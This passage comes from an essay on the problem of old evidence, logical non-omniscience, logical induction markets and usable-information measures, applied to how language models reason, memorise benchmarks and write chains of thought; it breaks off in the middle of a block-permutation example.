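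If evidence is defined by its history, whether a fact supports a theory depends on the order in which a person learns things. In one of Eells's examples, a person's credence in a theory starts at 0.5. It would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. If she learns E first, it raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and counts for the theory. If she learns F first, E lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8 and counts against it. Eells also describes a repair that Brian Skyrms suggested to him, which compares the probability of the theory given all the evidence with its probability given everything except E. Here those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against the theory in either order. The repair brings Eells close to Howson, since both now ask what a known fact contributes to the rest of the information.

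### Rival explanations and divided minds

Eva and Hartmann's proposal gives the deduction and the data a role each. A scientist's credence in h rises with her confidence in A, the claim that only h adequately explains e. She need not become certain of A, so Eva and Hartmann use a more general rule of Richard Jeffrey's in place of ordinary conditionalization:

new P(h) = P(h | A) × new P(A) + P(h | not A) × new P(not A)

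If h has a probability of 0.7 given A and 0.3 otherwise, raising the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.75 raises that of h from 0.4 to 0.6. The proposal explains why a derivation can add little support. If someone proves that a large class of rival theories all explain e, the probability of h barely rises when h is one of them. Howson's likelihood ratio gives the same result, because it falls towards 1 when the rivals also make e probable. But the proposal does not specify when A should become more probable. In Einstein's case, a calculation made A more probable, so a full account must also explain how a calculation can rationally change a credence.

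Fleisher's solution is to divide the mind into fragments, as Elga and Rayo do, with a separate fragment for each task. When a physicist evaluates relativity, she uses a fragment that leaves out the anomaly so that she can judge its importance fairly. She remains certain of the anomaly in the fragment she uses for astronomy questions. This solution works for present-day students as well as for Einstein, and it describes something the person actually does. Fleisher argues that Garber's small language and Howson's earlier solution were already forms of fragmentation, with unnecessary additions.

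Without limits, someone could choose whatever fragment gave the desired answer. Fleisher therefore requires a person's fragments to start from the same or similar credences, and limits how their background knowledge may differ. The credences in each fragment still obey the standard axioms, so the fragment for evaluating relativity would make the anomaly certain given the theory even before Einstein had calculated anything. Fleisher thinks it is an advantage that the account doesn't have to solve logical omniscience first, and for the question of support it is. But the account doesn't explain why Einstein changed his mind when he did.

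### What the calculation contributes

Howson answers the question of how strongly the data support a theory, while Garber was trying to answer a different one, about what a particular person should believe before she has worked out that support. A calculation can justify a change of credence by showing how existing evidence bears on a claim, without being further evidence about the world.

An example like Sprenger's can show the difference in numbers. Suppose h has a probability of 0.2 on information that leaves out e, and the scientist thinks there is a 0.25 chance that h entails e, whether or not h is true. If h is true and entails e, then e is certain. Otherwise e has a probability of 0.04.

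| What she has worked out | Likelihood ratio of e | Probability of h without e | Probability of h with e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| h entails e | 25 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| h does not entail e | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before the calculation, the probability of e if h is true is an average, 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28, which is 7 times 0.04. The calculation replaces this average with the correct value, either 1 or 0.04. In the column without e, this doesn't change the probability of h, which answers Howson's worry that arithmetic would be confirming physics. In the last column, it raises the probability of h from 0.64 to 0.86 or lowers it to 0.20.

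The example also shows how a person could count the same evidence twice. She has already multiplied her odds by 7 for the observation, and the proof justifies raising that factor to 25. If she instead multiplied by 7 and then by 25, her credence would reach 0.98. A model could make the same mistake by treating published data as one reason to believe a theory and its own derivation of the data as a second, independent reason.

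### Theories built to fit the facts

Accommodation means building a hypothesis h to fit facts e that are already known. Garber granted that someone who does this gains no support for h when she is later shown that it fits e. Eells goes further and says that e is then no evidence for h at all. This seems too strong. A detective may think of the gardener only because of a muddy footprint, but the footprint is still evidence against the gardener. Garber's claim is safer because it denies only that being shown the fit later adds support, and the detective already knew about the fit.

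Still, most people trust a prediction more than an accommodation. *State of the field* (2013) discusses a scientist who passes off data she has already gathered as a successful prediction, and quotes Michael Gardner, who called such a lie "a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". The natural explanation of why the lie is so serious is that it overstates the support for her theory, which it does only if a real prediction would have supported the theory more.

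*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains how a theory can fit existing data closely and still predict new data poorly. All measurements contain some random error, and a flexible enough theory can fit the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose someone measures a steadily rising quantity ten times. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points exactly, but only by swinging up and down, so it will probably be far off at the eleventh. *Model Selection* explains that one can always fit a given data set better by sacrificing simplicity, and that the remedy is to accept a somewhat worse fit from a simpler model.

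Outsiders often can't tell whether a theorist guarded against overfitting. Successful prediction of new data is evidence that she did, whereas a good fit to the data she used is not, because an overfitted theory fits those data at least as well as a sound one. Suppose that half of all theorists overfit, and that careful theorists predict a new result correctly 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. A correct prediction then raises the probability that this theorist was careful from 0.5 to 0.8. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If outsiders can inspect the method and see that it penalised needless complexity, they have less reason to demand a prediction.

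The argument also explains why the anomaly in Mercury's orbit could be such strong evidence for general relativity in 1915, although astronomers had known about it for decades. The theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to produce the extra 43 arcseconds per century. The strength of the evidence depends on whether a theorist could have used the data to shape the theory, and the date of the observation is only a rough guide to that.

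### When the training text contains the answer

A language model's training text contains the data on Mercury's orbit, general relativity, and a century of discussion of how well they agree. If the model derives the anomalous 43 arcseconds per century in its chain of thought, it may be reproducing a textbook. The model learns little from the derivation, because the agreement was hardly in doubt. An onlooker also learns little about the model's ability, because a model that could not do the calculation might produce the same text from memory.

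New hypotheses are harder to assess. Suppose a model proposes a theory about a well-studied disease and shows that it fits a dozen published findings. Those findings, or papers interpreting them, may have shaped the theory during training. Historians can search Einstein's papers and letters for the facts he had in mind, but a model's weights contain no such readable record. Until someone shows otherwise, a user should treat a theory's fit to widely published facts as accommodation and ask what the theory implies about facts not yet published.

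Benchmark questions that have leaked into the training text lose their value for the same reason. Suppose a strong model solves 80 per cent of new problems of some kind and a weak one solves 30 per cent. Ten correct answers to separate new problems multiply the odds that a model is strong by about 18,000. If the training text contains the questions with their answers, the score mainly measures memory, and the strong model might get 95 per cent right and the weak one 90. Ten correct answers then multiply the odds by only 1.7.

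Forecasting has its own version of this problem, called lookahead bias. Researchers want to test a model's foresight on past events, but its training data usually includes the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) write in *A Language Model from 1913* that apparent foresight could be "memorized hindsight". The simplest remedy is to tell the model to forget. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts that do this, including one from 2025 that tells the model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2019 might never mention a pandemic and still forecast heavy losses for airlines.

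### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, from about 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They put much of their work into removing traces of later times, such as library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers made almost entirely of words from the relevant historical passage, because answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern knowledge.

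Earlier projects show how easily traces of later text survive in historical training data. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, correctly named the person who was US president in 1936.

To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed comparatively flat. This is weaker evidence than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, used a similar test and found that probabilities also fell in other models of older text, whether or not their training text stopped in 1840. One of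 those models had been trained on a collection that contained the test text. Descriptions of later events may get lower probabilities partly because their style differs more from the models' training text. An average over thousands of events also can't rule out a single leaked fact, and a particular test may depend on only one fact.

Historical models are also still weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent, little better than guessing, and Talkie scored 35.6. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain part of the gap, but having less training text also handicaps the historical models.

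### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious use of such a model. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he calls it the Einstein Test. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

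The test would put the system in nearly the same position as Einstein. Its training text could include special relativity and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nothing connecting the anomaly to general relativity, which nobody had yet written. If the system produced the theory and then calculated the 43 arcseconds per century, it would have made a discovery, as Einstein did. An onlooker would also have strong evidence of the system's ability, since memory could not explain the result.

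The training text would have to be free of later physics, including any that modern models might introduce when developers use them to teach the system to follow instructions. The system would also have to choose its best theory before anyone looks, using only the evidence available in 1911. If it wrote ten thousand theories and a physicist who knows relativity picked out the one that matched, the physicist would have supplied part of the answer.

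*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, January 2026) argues that a language model could not find Einstein's assumptions, because the few observations available did not determine them and nobody can deduce a starting point. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a modern model could plausibly carry out the deductions if someone gave it the assumptions. His paper argues from history and does not report an experiment.

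Results later that year confirmed the part about deduction. The training text of the systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not have included the proof, because nobody had found one. Open problems therefore test reasoning cleanly, with no need to filter old books. They test Zahavy's main claim less directly, since Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859 and the systems did not have to invent it. A candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, produced in the same ten days in November, comes closer to what Einstein did. However, VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, and the 1911 test would remove that help.

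## How a probability can change with no new data

Garber's scientist changes her mind once, when she learns that the theory entails the anomaly. In practice, confidence changes many times before a calculation ends. A chess player likes a sacrifice, doubts it after noticing a defence, and likes it again after finding an answer to the defence. Mathematicians may grow more confident of a conjecture for decades before anyone proves it. A full theory of logical learning has to specify what credences should be while the reasoning is unfinished.

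### Probabilities that move with thought

I. J. Good called a probability that changes through thought alone an evolving probability, and later a dynamic one. *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977) applies the idea to chess. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so under perfect play every position is already a win, a loss or a draw, and a player with unlimited computing power would not need probabilities. A program that can look only a few moves ahead does need them, and its estimate changes as it looks further, even though the pieces haven't moved. The same happens in mathematics, where a credence of 0.1 in one value of Savage's remote digit of pi lasts only until somebody computes the digit. But as Garber complained, the idea does not determine how a credence should change.

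Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) models a person who has a limited list of sentences to think about. An implication constrains her credences only if she could prove it using sentences on the list. Suppose A implies B by one short step, B implies C by another, and C can be proved from A only through B. If B has never occurred to her, she may be more confident of A than of C. Once she thinks of B, it joins the list, and her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A, even though she has observed nothing new.

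This offers a way round Elga and Rayo's proof that anyone who respects every obvious step must respect every long proof, because a long proof passes through many sentences and most of them are not on the person's list. But Gaifman's constraint, like Good's idea, doesn't determine which credence she should change. When B occurs to her, she can restore coherence either by lowering her credence in A or by raising her credence in C.

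### Measuring how incoherent a person is

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's puzzle about the remote digit of pi and distinguish two existing replies. The first, which includes Gaifman's proposal, allows a person to have credences in some sentences without having credences in all their logical combinations. The second uses Good's character the Statistician's Stooge, who sees the data and passes on only part of it. If the Stooge describes the digit only as "X, a whole number from 0 to 9", the statistician can spread her credence evenly without incoherence. But she then ignores what she knows about X, which violates the principle that people should use all their evidence.

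Their own proposal keeps the strict standard and measures how far a person falls short of it. In de Finetti's betting game, the only coherent price for a ticket on a mathematical claim is the ticket's true value, so any uncertainty about pi counts as incoherence. The rate of incoherence is the loss a bookmaker can guarantee the person will suffer, divided by the size of the bets. One simple version divides by the total face value of the tickets.

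| Credences | Best bets for the bookmaker | Rate of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A | Sell a $1 ticket on each, for $1.05 in all | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| 0.9 in a logical truth | Buy a $1 ticket on it for $0.90 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 in each value of the twelfth digit of pi, which is 9 | Buy a $1 ticket on 9 for $0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 in each odd value, after working out that the digit is odd | Buy a $1 ticket on 9 for $0.20 | 0.8 |

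The last two rows show that the rate can fall as a calculation proceeds, so it gives "learning by computing" a definite meaning. The rate is less useful as a guide to belief. It ranks a sensible even spread over ten digits as far worse than an obvious error about A and not-A, and it gives a perfect score to someone who guesses 9 and is certain of it. The person also can't work out her own rate until she knows the digit, and by then she no longer needs the rate.

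### A market in mathematical sentences

Hacking protected his bettor by requiring that the bookmaker know no more than she does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead limits the bookmaker's computing time. In its imagined market, every sentence of a formal language has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner sets the prices, which express its credences, and must buy or sell at them. P_n(φ) is the price of φ's ticket on day n.

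Meanwhile a slow, trustworthy program outputs a growing list of theorems, and other programs, called traders, look for mistakes in the prices. Each trader receives all the prices up to day n and issues orders to buy and sell. Its computing time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, which rules out a trader that needs 2ⁿ steps.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's unsettled tickets under every assignment of true and false that passes the truth-table tests and agrees with the theorems published so far. These assignments resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, since some contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all these assignments and all days, has a fixed lower limit but no upper limit.

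Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, forever. The limit on losses matters because a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss can also expect to come out ahead eventually, but only by risking more and more.

Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the list of theorems includes "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader who buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each pays $5 for a collection worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

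A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their other results from this definition.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by describing a program that calculates the prices. Its first part is a market maker, which takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If it buys a ticket at 8 cents and sells at 12, there is some price in between at which it does neither. For many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the market maker searches through lists of prices until it finds a suitable one. On day n the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, so its total gain over all time is at most 1/2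 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

The search could fail if traders' orders didn't have to change continuously with price. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price. Continuous traders have to reduce their orders gradually near 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the prices of a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents.

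The rest of the program combines all possible traders into one firm. It lists the traders, makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy beyond its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), so that all the copies together can lose at most $2. Each day the firm includes more traders, and the market maker sets prices against the firm.

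No trader can exploit these prices. Suppose one could. It never risks more than a fixed amount, so a copy with a large enough budget would never reach its budget limit and would gain without bound. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would gain without bound too. But the market maker limits the firm's total gains to $1.

### What the prices learn

The price of each sentence eventually settles down:

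P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) as n grows without limit

If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents on each swing. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the ordinary axioms of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. A simpler program could also become certain of every theorem, by giving each sentence a probability of 0 until it found a proof, so the more interesting results concern prices before proofs are found.

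Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly, even if proving them takes very long. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1

For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. Anyone can prove it for a given input by running the program to the end. If the first run takes a day, the second ten days and the third a hundred, the tenth takes a billion days. Yet once the market has learned the pattern, a ticket on "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" trades close to $1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could buy a ticket whenever the price dropped below 95 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect the dollar and repeat.

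Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Take any sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly and that proof will eventually settle, and suppose that infinitely many of them have prices between a and b when the market first has to judge them. Then

(true sentences priced between a and b) / (all sentences priced between a and b) → a value from a to b

provided that the fraction settles down at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a remote digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true or false. If nobody can predict the digit, 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. After a true block of a billion, however, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far have been true, and the prices look terrible. The theorem then guarantees only that the frequency keeps coming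 back to the right range. Anyone who measures a reasoner's calibration on related questions runs the same risk, since a thousand questions that depend on one fact are closer to a single test than to a thousand.

Another theorem concerns the market's expectations about its own later prices. Let f(n) be some day after n, and let E_n be the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. Then, with an error that shrinks to nothing,

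P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)]

This is the martingale property, which researchers can also look for in a language model's stated confidence. The property alone does not make a reasoner sensible. A market might price a sentence at 0.5 and expect its later price to be 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later price is 0.5, as required, though the market expects to end up certain of the wrong answer. Another theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, given that its later price will be above 0.8, the market should now price the sentence at 0.8 or more.

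### Unseen digits of pi

Savage's digit is a good test of these results only if traders can't compute it in time. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so traders can compute that digit by day n, and the market's prices must come to reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no trader can compute those digits in time.

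Let φ_n be the claim that the nth of these remote digits is a 7. Suppose the market keeps pricing such claims at 15 cents. A trader can sell one ticket, which pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, wait however long it takes for someone to compute the digit, and then sell the next. The trader pays out on about one ticket in ten, so it earns 5 cents a ticket on average, or about $50 over 1,000 tickets. If the price is 5 cents, the trader can earn the same amount by buying. At 10 cents neither strategy makes a profit on average, and by the theorem P_n(φ_n) → 0.1.

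The result assumes that no efficient rule, including any rule based on the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of the digits in which 7 is more or less common. If someone found a quick test for whether a digit was odd, traders would buy "7" at 10 cents whenever the test showed an odd digit, because they would win one time in five. The price would move towards 20 cents for odd digits and 0 for even ones. Before anyone ran the test, the right price would still be 10 cents, the average of the two. When the full computation ends, the price of each claim goes to $1 or 0. The credence has changed twice without any observation of the outside world, and each earlier price was reasonable for a trader who had done only that much computation.

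The market's prices also come to reflect that exactly one of the ten claims about a digit's value is true, so those ten prices approach a total of $1 long before anyone knows which claim will pay. Hacking's axioms require the same total. Logical induction also explains how a reasoner can come to respect such a relation from examples, without having proved it.

### Guarantees that apply only in the long run

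All of these theorems concern what happens eventually, with no limit on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that anyone can take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore never rules out a particular credence on a particular day, whereas Hacking's axioms can. A person could hold absurd beliefs for their whole life, and those beliefs could still be the beginning of a logical inductor.

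The algorithm requires too much computation to run in practice. A naive search for the prices of ten sentences, to the nearest cent, would have to consider 101¹⁰ lists of prices, or about 10²⁰, and the real market adds sentences and traders every day. The algorithm also has no counterpart to Pettigrew's weighing of effort against benefit. It works through everything in a fixed order, however little depends on it.

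Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the way their algorithm updates its prices is "not very transparent". A price moves from 0.3 to 0.4 because the balance among a huge number of traders has shifted, and that shift may not correspond to any reason a person could state. The researchers leave open whether their inductor makes good use of old evidence, so the theory does not yet explain how far Einstein's confidence should have risen in November 1915.

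### The day a proof arrives

On Garber's account, someone who proves that h entails e conditionalizes on the entailment at once, so her earlier credences fully determine her new ones.

A logical inductor has no such rule for the day of the proof. The theorem joins the published list and rules out some worlds, but its price has to reach $1 only in the long run. The prices of related statements adjust as traders exploit connections they have noticed. If the theorem fits a familiar pattern, its price may already have been close to $1, and the proof changes little. Garrabrant and colleagues began their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a conjecture that had "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. Someone who gave it a probability of 0.95 then could raise that by only 0.05 on learning of the machine-checked proof that VentureBeat reported in November 2026.

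The two approaches can be combined. A logical inductor's prices conditional on a sentence themselves form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. Conditionalizing gives the immediate change in credence, and the market gives some reason to think the starting credences were sensible.

Both approaches assume that the proof is correct. The published theorems in logical induction are never wrong, and machine-checked proofs almost never are. A chain of thought can be wrong, so the guarantees would not apply to a model that treated each of its own derivations as a published theorem.

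### What checked cases are worth

Mathematicians often have numerical evidence for a general claim before they have a proof. For example, the claim may have held in every case anyone has checked. MacFie discusses an example from Kurt Gödel, the claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th digits of pi. Gödel held that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as one checks larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask for which n the probability would pass 0.999.

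There are n² − n − 1 digits strictly between the two positions. If the digits behave as though they were random, the chance that all of them are 0 is 1 in 100,000 for n = 3 and 1 in 100 billion for n = 4, and it keeps shrinking rapidly as n grows. The probability that the claim is true therefore passes 0.999 after a single check, at n = 2. Nearly all the support comes from the assumption of randomness, which the known digits of pi bear out, and hardly any from checking the claim itself.

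Many claims come with no such assumption, and then a long run of confirmed cases can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is 906,150,257, so someone could have checked the first 900 million cases without finding it. MacFie quotes Gottlob Frege's warning that numbers lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere.

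A passed check supports a claim only to the extent that a false claim would probably have failed it. For some claims, that probability is high. MacFie mentions results that suggest this for the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ in colour. If some map needed five colours, almost every sufficiently large map would contain it, so a large map chosen at random would almost certainly be a counterexample. If the chance of that were 99 per cent, finding that one such map needs only four colours would have a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the theorem. Pólya's conjecture passed hundreds of millions of checks but was false.

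Conditionalization turns such judgements into a number. If a person has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture and thinks a false one would have a 0.25 chance of surviving the checks so far, her credence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The 0.25 is hard to justify, and logical induction does not supply it. Garrabrant and colleagues open by asking how much Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes should have raised confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but their theorems give no figure.

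Checking cases of a general claim cannot always lead to certainty about it. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that confidence in a general claim should approach 1 as the checked cases come to include every case. No computable method can meet this condition and also be coherent in the limit. In the example of the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the market's price for the claim about each input gets close to $1 in turn, but its price for the general claim settles below $1 because the axioms do not prove it.

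MacFie argues that it makes little sense to ask whether 0.8 was the correct credence in one conjecture, because the best possible program for assigning a probability to a single settled question prints 1 or 0, whichever is right. We can only compare methods over a whole class of questions, weighing their accuracy against the computation they need.

### Is a trained network a market of this kind?

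Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to the ensemble methods of machine learning, which combine the predictions of many simpler models. A neural network also loosely resembles the algorithm. It draws on many partial regularities, and training strengthens those that led to good predictions, much as a market gives more influence to traders who have been right.

The payoffs differ, however. A model that learns to predict text is rewarded for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. Training on problems with checked answers is closer to a market that pays only for true statements, but it usually rewards the final answer and not the model's credences while working towards it. A logical inductor also keeps settling bets indefinitely, while a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. The theorems depend on a search for prices that no efficient trader can beat, and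 ordinary training includes no such search. If a model gives the ten possible values of a digit probabilities that add up to 1.3, a very simple trader can profit from it. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a model's credences, and researchers have to measure them.

Arithmetic on random numbers would suit such a measurement. A researcher could give a model two random twenty-digit numbers and ask, before it has reasoned, for the probability that a particular digit in the middle of their product is a 7. The answer can't be in the training text, and a computer can check it instantly. A good first answer is about 0.1. That would be a poor answer for the last digit, which the model can work out in one step because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The researcher could then ask again at several points in the calculation and see whether the probabilities stay calibrated.

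## What writing out its reasoning adds for a model

When a model multiplies two twenty-digit numbers step by step, the only new text it reads is its own. A basic theorem of information theory seems to show that this text cannot give it any new information about the answer.

### The proof that reasoning adds nothing

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an unknown quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average of log₂(1/P(y)) over its possible values y, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely digits has 2. The information that X carries about Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty:

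I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The data-processing inequality states that computing something from X, here called t(X), can never increase this amount:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Randomness added to the computation doesn't help if it is independent of Y. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality at each stage between a model's prompt and its output. The share of the information about the right answer that a model's output carries therefore can't exceed I(X; Y) / H(Y), the share already in the prompt.

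*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a version of this result for chains of thought in which a model tries to diagnose a pupil's misconception from an algebra answer. In a simpler case, suppose half of a class understands squares and the other half thinks squaring means doubling. When the teacher asks for 2², every pupil writes 4. A model that reads one pupil's 4 can reason about it at any length, but the probability that it writes any given chain is the same for both kinds of pupil. Every chain therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the right credence that the pupil understands squares stays at 0.5. Asking for 3² would settle the matter, because a pupil who understands squares would write 9 and one who doubles would write 6.

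The question leaves open what the pupil believes, but two numbers determine every digit of their product. H(Y | X) is then 0 before anyone calculates, so the prompt already carries all the information about the answer. Shannon's H(Y | X) assumes logical omniscience, because it measures the uncertainty that would remain for someone who had already worked out everything that follows from X. The inequality is a real limit on what thinking can reveal about the pupil, but for mathematics it describes an observer who already has the answer.

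### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for observers with limited computing power. They start with a set V of prediction methods that the observer can run. Each method f takes x and returns a probability for every value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves:

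H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of log₂(1 / f[x](y))

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty when the observer sees X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's measure.

Suppose someone multiplies two random 500-digit primes and publishes only the product N. Let Y be the last digit of the smaller prime, which is 1, 3, 7 or 9 with about equal probability. N determines Y, so it carries 2 bits of Shannon information about Y. But if V contains only methods that run within a second, and none of them beats guessing, the usable information is 0. Once someone has factored N and written down the primes, a quick method can read off the digit, and the usable information rises to 2 bits. A partial calculation that justified a credence of 0.7 in one digit and 0.1 in each of the others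 would provide about 0.64 bits.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which becomes useful to a reader only after decryption. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes such cases as creating information in violation of the data-processing inequality. But the inequality still holds, because it is a theorem about Shannon's measure of information, and V-information is a different measure that does not obey it.

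V-information is an average over many questions. For a single N, the best quick method is one that happens to print the right digit. MacFie found the same difficulty with asking for the correct credence in one conjecture. V-information is also never negative, because Xu and colleagues assume that the observer can always ignore X. But the models that answered the fruit question sometimes failed to ignore it.

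### Epiplexity, or structure that a learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-information limits how long a prediction method may run but not how long it takes to find one. They also want to separate learnable structure from noise. For a given kind of data X, they look for the program P that runs within a time limit T and minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

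The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that much computing power can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this learner. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and plotting its prediction error during training. The area between this curve and the final error approximates the information the network has absorbed.

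Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. The researchers trained language models to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
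|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted the rows well | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, and an observer with unlimited computing power could apply any of them exactly. For a limited learner, the same amount of computation produced something trivial, something that looked like noise, or something worth studying, depending on the rule. So computation that creates information in this sense doesn't always create useful information.

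Epiplexity describes learning from a large body of data, so it applies more directly to training than to a single chain of thought. In an experiment closer to chain-of-thought reasoning, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row under rule 54 directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better. Above a certain threshold, writing out the rows suddenly worked better, probably because the network had learned to apply the simple rule step by step instead of relying on a growing number of shortcuts.

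Finzi and colleagues also prove a result about coherence. Suppose there are K equally likely pairs of primes, where K is far too large to search, and every pair has a different product. By Bayes' theorem,

P(pair | product) = P(pair) × P(product | pair) / P(product) = (1/K) × 1 / (1/K) = 1

A model that can multiply but not factor gets all three terms on the right side of Bayes' theorem correct, but violates the theorem because it has a low credence in the correct pair of factors when it sees only their product. More generally, if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, an assumption that modern cryptography relies on, then no efficient model that predicts such a function correctly in the easy direction can also be fully coherent. This supports Hacking's decision to weaken the axioms, since even a model that makes the best possible use of limited time would fail a demand for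 full coherence.

### Why a single pass is shallow

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. A model makes one pass through the stack for each token it writes. Each layer can process every position in the text at once, so a longer text allows more parallel work but no more sequential steps within a pass. Each token the model writes, however, becomes part of the input to the next pass, which starts again at the bottom of the stack. This lets the model build on intermediate results from earlier passes.

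Suppose five blocks stand in a row and a model receives a long list of instructions, each of which is either "swap the first two" or "move the last to the front". A chain of thought can record the row after every instruction:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the first two | B E A C D |
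| Move the last to the front | D B E A C |

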